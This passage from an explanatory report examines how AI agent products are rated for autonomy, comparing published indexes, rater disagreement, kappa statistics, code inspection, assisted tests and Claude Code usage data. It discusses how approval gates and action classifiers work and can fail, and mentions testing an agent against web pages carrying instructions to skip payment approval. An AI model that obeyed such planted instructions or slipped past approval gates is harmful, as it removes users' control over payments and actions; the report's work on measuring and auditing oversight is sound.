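| L3 (consultant) | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent, GitHub Copilot Agent |
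| L4 (approver) | SWE-agent, Manus, Devin |
| L5 (observer) | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The list is meant to illustrate the levels, so each system has only one level and most placements are unexplained. Several of the systems, including IdeaSynth, Cocoa and Co-Gym, come from academic research and are not commercial products.

The list and the Index mostly agree where they cover similar products, but the Index allows more variation. Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, is at L2, while ChatGPT Agent is at L2 to L4. Both let the user take over the browser. Gemini Deep Research is at L3, the bottom of the range that Staufer and colleagues give for deep research. Manus is at L4, although the Index classes it as a chat product, and chat products are supposed to stop at L3.

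The ratings differ most at the top level, L5. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues' two L5 examples were Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, a research system that carries out experiments and writes papers about them. Neither was an ordinary commercial product. Feng and colleagues thought developing L5 agents might be justified in closed environments, where mistakes can't affect the outside world. Six months later, the Index included L5 ratings for commercial products that operate web browsers and business databases.

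Products may have become more autonomous in those six months. Breeze's rating suggests that the difference may also come from how the products were rated. Staufer and colleagues rated the most autonomous setup that a business could easily choose, whereas Feng and colleagues gave each system a single typical level. The two lists share too few products to show how much each explanation contributes.

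Ratings can be harder to compare when products share a brand name. Microsoft Copilot is L1 on the June list and GitHub Copilot Agent is L3, while the Index includes agents built in Microsoft Copilot Studio among those it describes as running at L3 to L5. A rating for "Copilot" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which product.

### Ratings after December 2025

The Index describes products as they were on December 31, 2025. Staufer and colleagues presented the paper at a conference in Montreal in June 2026, with the same 30 products and cutoff date. The AI Agent Index website is still headed "2025 Edition", and the researchers accept corrections through an online form. They also archived the web pages they cited, so readers can check a rating against the evidence available at the time.

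Some of the products no longer exist in the form that researchers rated. OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT Agent mode with another way of using a browser in the cloud, according to AI Agent Store's directory page *ChatGPT Agent* (sources checked in August 2026). OpenAI also discontinued the Atlas browser on August 9, 2026, and moved its agent features into ChatGPT and Codex, according to IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Atlas* (2025, updated in August 2026).

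Online directories also rate products, but usually with less explanation, and their results can be very different. Agentic Directory's *Browser Use*, from March 2026, labels the tool an "Adaptive Collaborator" that carries out plans with the user's approval. The Index rates the tool L5, with no approval requirements. The directory seems to add up points the way Agentic.ai does. If so, "with your approval" may reflect a middling total rather than an approval step that anyone found in the product.

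AI Agent Store gives products an autonomy score out of 100, which it calls subjective. ChatGPT Agent scores 87, and Atlas scores 41 in AI Agent Store's *ChatGPT Atlas*. The Index's general ranges suggest the opposite order, with ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4 and browsers, the category that includes Atlas, at L4 to L5. The category range is a poor guide to any single browser, as Opera Neon shows, so this comparison doesn't prove the directory wrong. But readers can't check either score against the product, because the directory doesn't define what a product scoring 41 or 87 can do.

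## Why do raters disagree about the same product?

Raters can disagree even when they explain what each level means. Claude Code is a useful test because so many people have rated it. Staufer and colleagues rate it on the scale by Feng and colleagues, and *Autonomy Levels*, a guide for product managers, uses a reworded version of the same scale. The scale in *Five levels of AI coding agent autonomy* (Holkeri, 2026) is based on how much an agent does before it returns to its user for feedback. Every's *The Eight Levels of AI Adoption* describes ways of working with AI, and *I counted nine kinds of agents* (Beda, 2026) sorts products into a grid with three degrees of autonomy. Two academic papers, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) and *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), divide coding tools into just two groups.

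| Source | Scale | Claude Code's place | What the rating covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | L1 to L5 | L1 to L4 | All its modes |
| *Autonomy Levels* | L1 to L5, reworded | L3 | The default mode |
| Every | Eight levels of AI adoption | 4 | Work done without approvals |
| Holkeri | Five levels for coding agents | 3, or 4 on a schedule | Unattended runs through the code-hosting service GitHub |
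| Beda | Autocomplete, chat, fully autonomous | Chat | Multi-step work under a developer's supervision |
| Rahman and colleagues | Human-supervised, fully autonomous | Human-supervised | Code written in unknown modes |
| *Code with Me or for Me?* | Copilots, coding agents | Coding agent | What the tool is able to do |

Most of these ratings differ because the scales define their levels differently. At Every's Level 4, people skip approvals, let the agent finish and review the result. At Holkeri's Level 3, they hand over a task and come back to a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main code. These are nearly the same way of working, so the 4 and the 3 are consistent. The two 3s are more misleading because Holkeri's describes an agent working alone in the cloud, while the one in *Autonomy Levels* describes a default mode in which Claude Code asks before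 it edits files or runs commands.

Two academic papers also group the same products differently, but they can both be right because they use different criteria. *Code with Me or for Me?* puts Claude Code with Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, because it groups tools by whether they can carry out the same actions as a human developer. Rahman and colleagues separate the two because they group tools by how closely people supervise them.

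Two ratings really disagree only if they differ after applying the same definitions to the same mode at about the same time. Replit Agent, which builds apps from a description, comes closer to this than Claude Code does. Feng and colleagues gave it L3 in June 2025, while *Autonomy Levels*, citing their scale, gives it L5. Users can request changes during the work at L3 but can't give any input at L5. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes Replit as a platform where people build applications through conversation, which hardly fits L5. *Autonomy Levels* doesn't explain its rating. The product may have changed, or the rating may be based on the guide's looser summary of L5, "AI executes fully, human monitors".

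### One name, several modes

Jha and colleagues define their own six levels for coding tools, L0 to L5, by what an agent may do without permission and what a person must still approve. They say the levels describe how someone uses an agent, not the agent itself. The same coding agent can be at their L2 when the programmer approves each set of changes, and at their L4 when it works unattended in the cloud and the programmer reviews only the finished result. The difference matters for security because at L4 a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked for it.

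Every lists Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at Levels 3, 4 and 7. At Level 3 the agent asks for approval between steps, at Level 4 the user skips the approvals, and at Level 7 a person manages several long-running agents. A reader who knows only that someone "uses Codex" can't tell which level applies.

Raters also differ over whether optional settings count. Staufer and colleagues gave Claude Code a range that includes a mode the user has to turn on. Uncaged Minds, whose author runs the Agentic.ai directory, judged the coding tool Aider by its default settings. Aider got 7 out of 36 points, partly because it doesn't test its work and try again unless the user turns on "auto-test".

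Sometimes nobody recorded the mode. Rahman and colleagues studied how long code lasts before someone changes it, using 2,794 pull requests from people and coding agents. They knew which agent was behind a pull request but not how closely anyone had supervised it, so they put Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Codex in a "human-supervised" group and noted that they couldn't verify the degree of oversight. The "fully-autonomous" group contained only Devin, with 87,634 lines of code.

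That choice could affect the study's results. Code from the supervised group generally lasted longer than human code, but the result for Devin depended on the method of analysis. Claude Code contributed 48,182 lines, so if a rater moved it to the autonomous group, it would supply more than a third of that group's code.

Rating each mode separately and marking the default would remove much of this disagreement, but not all of it, because modes don't always have clear boundaries. Claude Code has detailed permission settings, so one user might let it edit files freely but not run commands, and another might do the opposite. Experienced users are also more likely to approve actions automatically, according to research that Osmani describes, so the default may be a poor guide to how they use the product.

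### Sales pages as evidence

Uncaged Minds gave Devin 14 points out of 36 in May 2026, after an automated evaluation collected Cognition's marketing pages instead of the documentation for Devin 2.0. The documentation describes "Self-Healing Code", a feature that has Devin read the error logs, change its code and try again when the code fails to compile or fails a test. The directory's adaptation criterion required exactly this evidence. The author now thinks Devin should have 17 or 18 points, which would move it from below Kilo Code, at 15, to level with tools near the top of the list.

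Marketing pages made a product look less agentic because the directory gives points for specific, documented behaviour, and a slogan about autonomous engineering describes none. The author notes that hardly anyone documents the absence of a feature, so the directory scores a tool conservatively when it finds no evidence. A low score can therefore mean that a tool lacks a feature or that its maker described the feature somewhere else.

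A rater who accepts a company's description can make the opposite mistake. Rahman and colleagues put Devin in the fully autonomous group because Cognition describes it as an autonomous software engineer to which developers delegate whole tasks. They may well be right about Devin, but the same method would give the same rating to a product whose company exaggerated.

Raters can reduce these errors by using product documentation, linking each rating to the passage that supports it, and recording "no evidence found" separately from "no". Staufer and colleagues make this last distinction, and they found no public information for 227 of their 1,350 fields. Uncaged Minds proposes that companies claim their own listings and supply proof. This would probably have prevented the Devin error, but the evidence would then come from the people with the most to gain from a high score. Even good documentation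 describes how a product should behave, which may not be how it behaves on a difficult task.

### Why companies want the label

The research and advisory company Gartner (2025) defines "agent washing" as rebranding existing products, such as chatbots and AI assistants, as agents when they lack "substantial agentic capabilities". In June 2025 it estimated that of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI, only about 130 actually sold it. That is at most 6.5%, if "thousands" means at least 2,000.

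The estimate is hard to check because Gartner's announcement doesn't list the 130 companies or give the test they passed, and "substantial" could mean many things. Gartner also sells advice on choosing technology, so it benefits when buyers distrust companies' own labels. But those companies do have a clear incentive to exaggerate. In a poll of 3,412 people at a Gartner webinar in January 2025, 61% said their organisation had already invested in agentic AI.

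Customer disappointment is weaker evidence of agent washing, because a genuine agent can still perform badly. A later survey by Gartner (2025) found that 45% of marketing technology leaders who were trying or using AI agents thought vendors' agents fell short of the business performance the vendors had promised.

Gartner's definition combines two kinds of exaggeration. A company that calls a chatbot an agent overstates how much the product does without its user. Gartner also includes robotic process automation, software that repeats a fixed sequence of steps such as copying figures from one program to another. This software may operate all night without supervision, so calling it an agent overstates how much it decides, not how independently it works. A crawl, walk, run rating can expose the renamed chatbot, but renamed automation could correctly be rated "run" if it contains an AI model.

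Buyers can ask a company to name one action its product takes without approval and to demonstrate it. They can also use an independent rater, who has less reason than the company to exaggerate. The company still influences both checks because it writes the documentation and chooses what to demonstrate.

### Products that change level

GitHub Copilot was released in June 2021, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). It suggested the next lines of code or a whole function, and the programmer decided whether to accept them, so it was at crawl. In May 2025, GitHub launched the Copilot coding agent. As Holkeri explains, a programmer can assign it a problem, and it edits a copy of the code in the cloud, runs the tests and opens a draft pull request. Since the agent carries out these steps itself, it is clearly past crawl.

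Later ratings of Copilot still varied. In August 2025, *AI Agentic Programming* used GitHub Copilot as an example of an assistant with limited autonomy, but noted that GitHub Copilot Agent was beginning to close the gap. In April 2026, *Agentic Education* reported that Copilot had an agent mode that could edit several files and use a terminal. A month later, Beda still listed it under autocomplete.

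These descriptions could all be accurate, because Copilot kept autocomplete, its least agentic feature, when GitHub added agents. A rater who remembers the 2021 product and one who has just tried the coding agent can each point to a feature that supports their rating.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, changed more completely. Beda wrote in May 2026 that it had been "firmly in the autocomplete cell" a year earlier, but that Cursor 3, released in 2026, was built around managing several agents in parallel. In between, according to Holkeri, Cursor let people start agents from the messaging service Slack in June 2025 and added long-running agents in February 2026. Beda sensibly accounts for the change by listing "early Cursor" under autocomplete and Cursor in the row above.

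Putting a date and version number on each rating would explain many such conflicts. The rating would still go out of date when the product changed, and companies can update cloud products without users installing anything. People can then go on quoting the old rating for years.

### Words that leave the decision to the rater

At Level 1 of Osmani's scale, an agent asks before doing "anything consequential", a phrase Osmani doesn't define. Companies that make agents interpret it differently. Staufer and colleagues found that three coding agents ask before sensitive operations such as editing a file or running a command, while four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments.

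Suppose a browser agent submits a job application without asking but stops before any payment. A rater who considers only payments consequential would place it at Osmani's Level 1, while one who also considers job applications consequential would have to place it higher. Both have seen the same behaviour, so another demonstration wouldn't settle their disagreement.

Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the setting. *Separating Capability from Permission* counts a coding agent's changes to a stored project as reversible because the system keeps earlier versions, but it does not count an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process as reversible. The coding changes would be less clearly reversible if each one went straight to a live website, because customers could act on a mistake before anyone restored the old version.

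Staufer and colleagues require the agents in their index to operate with "minimal human oversight", which is similarly ambiguous. A person who checks an agent's work for two minutes at the end of the day spends little time on oversight. But if none of the work takes effect until that check, the person still controls all of it.

Raters can also disagree when they use the working definitions, because a product's rating can depend on how they describe its task. If the Copilot coding agent's task is to propose a fix, the agent completes it and the programmer checks it afterwards, which is run. If the task is to fix the main code, the agent has to wait for someone to accept the pull request, which is walk. The definition of walk also refers to "consequential" actions without listing them, so raters have to decide which actions count.

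A list of specific actions is better than an adjective such as "consequential". A rater could treat payments, deletions, messages to other people and publication as consequential in every rating, and define each task by its end point. No list will cover everything, and some entries will need limits. Most people would probably treat a $5 payment differently from a $5,000 one, but they might not agree on the threshold.

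### How to measure agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how consistently different people apply a set of categories. The simplest measure is the percentage of items that two raters put in the same category. In this invented example, raters A and B independently place 20 products.

| | B: crawl | B: walk | B: run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: crawl** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| **A: walk** | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
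| **A: run** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

They agree on 4 + 7 + 3 = 14 products, or 70%, but some of that agreement would happen by luck. Each rater puts a quarter of the products at crawl, half at walk and a quarter at run. If they assigned levels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 37.5% of the products on average.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, it divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

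kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. According to the guide, people generally consider values above 0.6 acceptable. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) uses bands from the statisticians Landis and Koch, in which 0.52 is "moderate". A related measure, Fleiss' kappa, works for more than two raters.

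Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between crawl and run as no worse than one between crawl and walk. Weighted kappa counts one-step disagreements less than two-step ones. In all six disagreements in the example, the ratings are one step apart. If each counts half as much as a two-step disagreement, weighted kappa is 0.60, and if each counts a quarter as much, it is 0.70. Neither choice is more correct, because the scale doesn't define the distances between levels, so anyone who publishes a weighted kappa should also give the weights.

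Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all the products are at one level. Suppose raters A and B both place 18 of 20 products at walk. Of the other two, A places one at run and the other at walk, and B does the reverse. They agree on 90% of the products, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* reports a milder case, in which raters agreed on 95% of labels on average but kappa was only moderate. The paper recommends reporting kappa with the percentage agreement and a measure that is less sensitive to uneven categories.

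### Published figures for agreement

No published study appears to report chance-corrected agreement between people who independently assigned autonomy levels to the same AI products. Staufer and colleagues report a low discrepancy rate, but it combines all their fields, so it doesn't show how well raters agreed on autonomy levels specifically. *Separating Capability from Permission* says that levels should lead different reviewers to consistent conclusions, but leaves studying how their judgements vary to future work.

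The nearest agreement figures are for work tasks. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts judged how far AI could automate tasks and how much human involvement was feasible, with at least two experts rating each task. Agreement on human involvement was 0.511 by Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers used extra reviews to keep each task's ratings close together, so agreement might otherwise have been lower. Products could be easier to rate than tasks because people can inspect their settings, or harder because they have several modes.

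In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper about an open AI model for mathematics and search, nine of the project's main contributors each rated AI's autonomy in 11 kinds of research and development work on a five-level scale. Only one of the 99 ratings was at the top level, where AI also sets research objectives. The levels assigned to the tasks ranged from L2 to L4, and the paper concludes that a level for each task is more informative than one for the whole workflow. The raters were colleagues judging their own project, so outsiders might have agreed less.

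A study of product ratings would also need to report agreement on autonomy separately. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 for all the qualities its raters judged pooled together, higher than the average for the individual qualities. Pooling could easily raise the figure for product ratings too, if raters agree about prices and release dates but not about autonomy levels.

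High agreement wouldn't prove that the ratings were correct. Two raters who read the same Cognition marketing pages might both have given Devin 14 points, and their kappa wouldn't have shown that the product documentation supported a higher score.

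## Can a product's level be measured instead of judged?

Some researchers take their evidence from a product's code, its behaviour in a test, or records of how people use it, rather than from what companies publish about it.

### Settings in the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored agents by reading their orchestration code, without running them. Orchestration code is the ordinary software that passes text to and from the language model, runs its tools and determines when it stops. Their scoring guide lists settings to look for and matches each setting's value to lower, middle or higher autonomy.

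The guide is for AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications on five attributes. The first two attributes in the table concern the agent's possible impact, and the other three concern people's oversight of the agent. The last column shows the raters' agreement as Fleiss' kappa.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications rated higher | Kappa |
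|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Full access to the internet and the computer it runs on | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | No limit on how long agents interact | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
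| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | No logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

The human-in-the-loop attribute is the closest to a crawl, walk, run rating. In AutoGen it depends mainly on one setting with three values, "always", "terminate" and "never". A rater can find this setting quickly, without relying on anyone's description of the product. But even "always" doesn't guarantee that the agent waits for approval. If the developer has also given the agent an automatic reply, the agent may carry on after a delay when nobody answers, so the user has only a chance to object.

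The raters scored each attribute separately and didn't give any application an overall level. Kappa for all the attributes together was 0.64, although the five separate figures average about 0.54. The raters agreed least about actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks alongside AutoGen. This disagreement is a serious weakness for a crawl, walk, run rating, because a rater has to know what a product can do to tell whether it is past crawl.

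Some judgement also remains in the human-in-the-loop scores. Two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG_Ollama, each have one component agent that consults a person and others that never do. The scoring guide puts mixed settings in the middle, but the researchers rated Dream Team above the middle and GraphRAG_Ollama below it. They may have had a good reason, because a person can be the main source of input in one application and only a fallback in another, and the setting doesn't show which.

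Code also can't show how often an agent will stop in practice. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several sources of information is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, even though both could have the same setting. On platforms such as AutoGen Studio, customers build their own agents, so the platform's code shows only the range of levels they can choose from.

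An agent that adapts to its user is even harder to rate from its code. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype coding agent that records which commands its user approves or rejects and how the user edits its proposals. It uses these records to write its own policies about when to ask for help. Two programmers could install identical copies, and after a month one copy might ask before most commands while the other rarely asks. A rater could learn from the code that the level can change, but would need each user's policies to determine the level.

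### Testing how much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how the user and the agent interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent works on a set of tasks while a user stands by. The user can be a person or another AI agent.

In the first round, the user gives no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success threshold, T, it is L5. If it falls short, in the next round the user acts as an L4 user would, such as by approving or rejecting actions. The user adds L3 feedback in the round after that, and keeps increasing the help until the agent reaches T. The user records the help in a log or diary, which the evaluator compares with the descriptions of the levels.

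Suppose a travel agent of this kind attempts 100 bookings in each round. It can pay for flights without approval, but it can also take advice. The scores are invented.

| Help available | Level tested | Correct bookings |
|---|---|---|
| None | L5 | 64 |
| Approvals and missing passwords | L4 | 79 |
| Advice and preferences as well | L3 | 92 |
| A user who shares the work | L2 | 97 |

The same agent is L5 after one round if T is 60%, but L3 after three rounds if T is 90%. Feng and colleagues don't specify a value for T, so an evaluator would have to choose one that suits the task. A threshold of 60% is probably too low for a booking agent, since few travellers would want one that gets 36 trips in 100 wrong.

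An assisted evaluation can take a lot of work, since an L1 rating takes five rounds. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects. With T at 90%, an evaluator who starts at L3 sees the agent pass there and then fail at L4, and can stop after two rounds.

### Needing help and asking for it

The more basic problem is that this test measures how much help an agent needs, while the scale is defined by how much user involvement the agent's developers designed it to have, which is often different.

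Under this test, a product can move up a level by becoming more capable, without becoming more autonomous. Suppose the developer of the travel agent replaces its language model with a better one, and unaided bookings rise from 64 to 93. With T at 90%, the agent moves from L3 to L5, although the developer hasn't changed when the agent consults the traveller or what the traveller can control.

The error is more dangerous when it makes the rating too low. With the original model and T at 90%, the agent is rated L3, the level at which an agent consults its user, but in the first round it completed 36 wrong bookings without consulting anyone. A worse model could lower the agent's rating further, which would make a product that makes many unchecked mistakes sound closely supervised.

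The test works better when an approval gate blocks the agent. A product that always chooses the right flight but stops at the payment page would complete no bookings in the first round and all of them once a user gave approval, so it would correctly be rated L4. If the evaluator switched the gate off to see what the agent could do alone, the product would be rated L5, but that rating would not describe the product travellers use.

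Feng and colleagues also offer a better principle, measuring the involvement an agent requests. Lassiter and Bent repeat this recommendation and note that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. An evaluator could apply the principle by having the standby user help only when the agent asks. The log would then record what the agent asked for, when it stopped, and what it did if nobody answered. Those facts and the controls the product gives its user would determine the level. The success rate would separately measure capability, and the level wouldn't depend on T.

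Even this version would depend on which tasks are chosen. The choice of tasks may be why Staufer and colleagues' annotators never saw Comet ask for approval. A test of a shopping agent should therefore include a large payment and a declined card, as well as ordinary purchases.

### The evidence behind an autonomy certificate

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for agents. To get one, a developer would have to submit an "autonomy case", which argues that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.

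For a travel product at L4, the objective might be that it never pays without the traveller's approval. The argument would be that the payment tool stays locked until the traveller approves. The evidence could include the code for the lock and the results of several hundred attempted purchases, some involving web pages containing instructions to skip approval. The scope might be one model with a fixed set of tools on three airline websites.

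A company, a nonprofit or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute could issue the certificate. If the issuer's own tests didn't support the case, it would ask the developer to revise the agent or the case. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. If the developer later made a small change, the issuer could review the updated case more quickly than the original.

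An assisted evaluation that measures how much help an agent needs would be poor evidence for such a case. An agent that needs advice to make 90% of bookings correctly won't necessarily wait for advice before it pays. A lock in the code is stronger evidence because it limits what the agent can do even when it chooses badly. Code inspection could therefore be more than a preliminary step, at least for products whose limits are in ordinary code, not just in instructions to the model.

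### How people use Claude Code

A product's design doesn't show how much independence its users give it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of the company's own records. One is a set of Claude Code sessions, which the researchers could follow from start to finish. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. The API sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could analyse only single actions, not whole sessions.

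In the Claude Code data, a turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the product more and given it more ambitious work.

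People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

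Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The reasons it stopped are more useful for assigning a level than the number of stops. It offered the user a choice between approaches, which is typical of L3, in 35% of cases. It asked for approval or confirmation before acting, which is typical of L4, in only 11%.

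Data from outside the company gives a different impression. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to have their work with coding agents logged publicly. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. The paper reports that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, while users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and objected to the agent's output in another 45.7%.

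The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Anthropic compares Claude's questions with interruptions, which are uncommon, and Baumann and colleagues include several other agents. Their volunteers are early adopters who work on public projects, so they may not be typical.

Baumann and colleagues also measured who wrote the code, and found that in 41% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the lines the developer kept. The most common type of user in those sessions was the "expert nitpicker", who corrects the agent in detail, so an agent can write all the code and still be at the walk level.

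### Scores for single actions

For the API data, Anthropic had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of each tool call from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions.

| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks on the health of computer systems | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
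| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |

These scores can't be converted into levels, because the researchers deliberately let Claude use its general judgement instead of defining what each number meant. They use the scores to compare actions. They also couldn't tell whether an action was real, so some of the trades behind the low risk score for cryptocurrency trading could have been simulated.

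Claude detected some human involvement in 73% of tool calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic calls these estimates upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. But they are upper bounds only on the involvement visible in the records. The true figure could be higher, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

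Anthropic also uses "autonomy" differently from Feng and colleagues, who treat it as a design decision. Anthropic treats it as the combined result of the model, the user and the product. Usage data can show that people run a product with little supervision, but only the code or a test can show whether the product would have stopped for them.

### Why running time is a weak measure

The length of a turn is an unreliable measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner without being any less independent, and so does an agent that divides a job among several others. Turn length also doesn't show how much a product does outside the conversation. A product that spends 30 minutes reading for a research report changes nothing there, while one that buys a ticket in 20 seconds does.

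Agents spend some long turns mostly waiting. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code records from early 2026, puts the 99.9th percentile of turn length at 94 minutes. In a small sample of these long turns, one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another ran a check every ten minutes without producing anything.

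METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a different measure called the "time horizon", which also uses minutes and hours but describes the difficulty of tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to complete most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

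An agent with a five-hour horizon can therefore do about half of the tasks that take a person five hours. It doesn't necessarily run for five hours itself, since METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Jellyfish Research confuses task length with running time when it uses METR's trend to predict that agents will be able to run for as long as four hours by the end of 2026.

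Anthropic cites a horizon of nearly five hours for its model Claude Opus 4.5 and contrasts it with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes. It warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but still concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. The conclusion may be right, but these figures are weak support for it. An agent that worked six times as fast as a person would need only 50 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours, which is close to the length of those turns.

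METR's tests also have the agent work alone on a well-specified task with no real consequences, whereas in Claude Code the user can interrupt and the agent can ask questions. The horizon measures the model's capability, so a product built on a model with a long horizon may still ask the user before every edit.

METR's estimates have risen quickly. The tasks it used until mid-2026 gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Progress was weaker on tasks that require judgement.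 When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none useful.

Equal increases in the horizon don't represent equal gains in capability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

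### Decisions, actions and a new default

Counting decisions avoids some of the problems with measuring time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

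These figures correspond quite closely to the L1 to L5 scale's questions of who plans and who executes. The average session is near L2, where the user and the agent share the planning, but the agent does more of the execution than L2 suggests. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, with about eight when the user kept control of execution and 16 when Claude did most of the planning.

The study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. Agents that work without a person in the conversation are the most likely to be at the run level, so the averages probably understate how independently Claude Code works overall.

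Claude Code's default level has also changed since these studies. It used to ask the user to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" since August 14, 2026, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product returns to manual approval.

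Under the working definitions, this change moved the default from walk to run for most tasks, because an approval gate requires permission from the user, not from a classifier. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, auto mode is closest to L4, since the agent can still turn to the user when it is blocked. An older rating of the default mode no longer applies to people on those plans. A certificate for the product's highest level might not have changed, because users could already turn approvals off.

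Many people were already giving the product more freedom than its old default did. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Users who did see permission prompts approved 97% of them, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Asking users to approve a plan may therefore be better than asking them to approve a long series of separate commands.

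Most of the commands were probably safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't paying attention. But an approval doesn't prove that the user understood the action, either. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that those who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. A rater who only counted approvals could overestimate how much control these developers had.

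### Choosing a method

A buyer will usually learn the most from a short test on their own tasks, in the mode they intend to use, with a colleague who helps only when the product prompts for help. Most buyers can't inspect a commercial product's code or see how other customers use it, and published averages may not apply to them. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that handles invoices.

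A vendor has both the code and the usage records. It can inspect the code before each release to catch a new tool or a changed default that would alter the product's level. After the release, usage records can show whether people use the product as its designers expected. If most customers switch off an approval gate, for example, the vendor should report this alongside the product's official level. A new product has no usage records, so its first rating has to come from code and tests.

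An outside auditor who needs to confirm that an agent never exceeds a certain level should start with the code, then try to get a working copy past its limits. Reading the code helps the auditor find the gates to test, and testing can reveal a gate that doesn't work. Usage records can show whether the agent has exceeded the level in practice, but they are harder to get.

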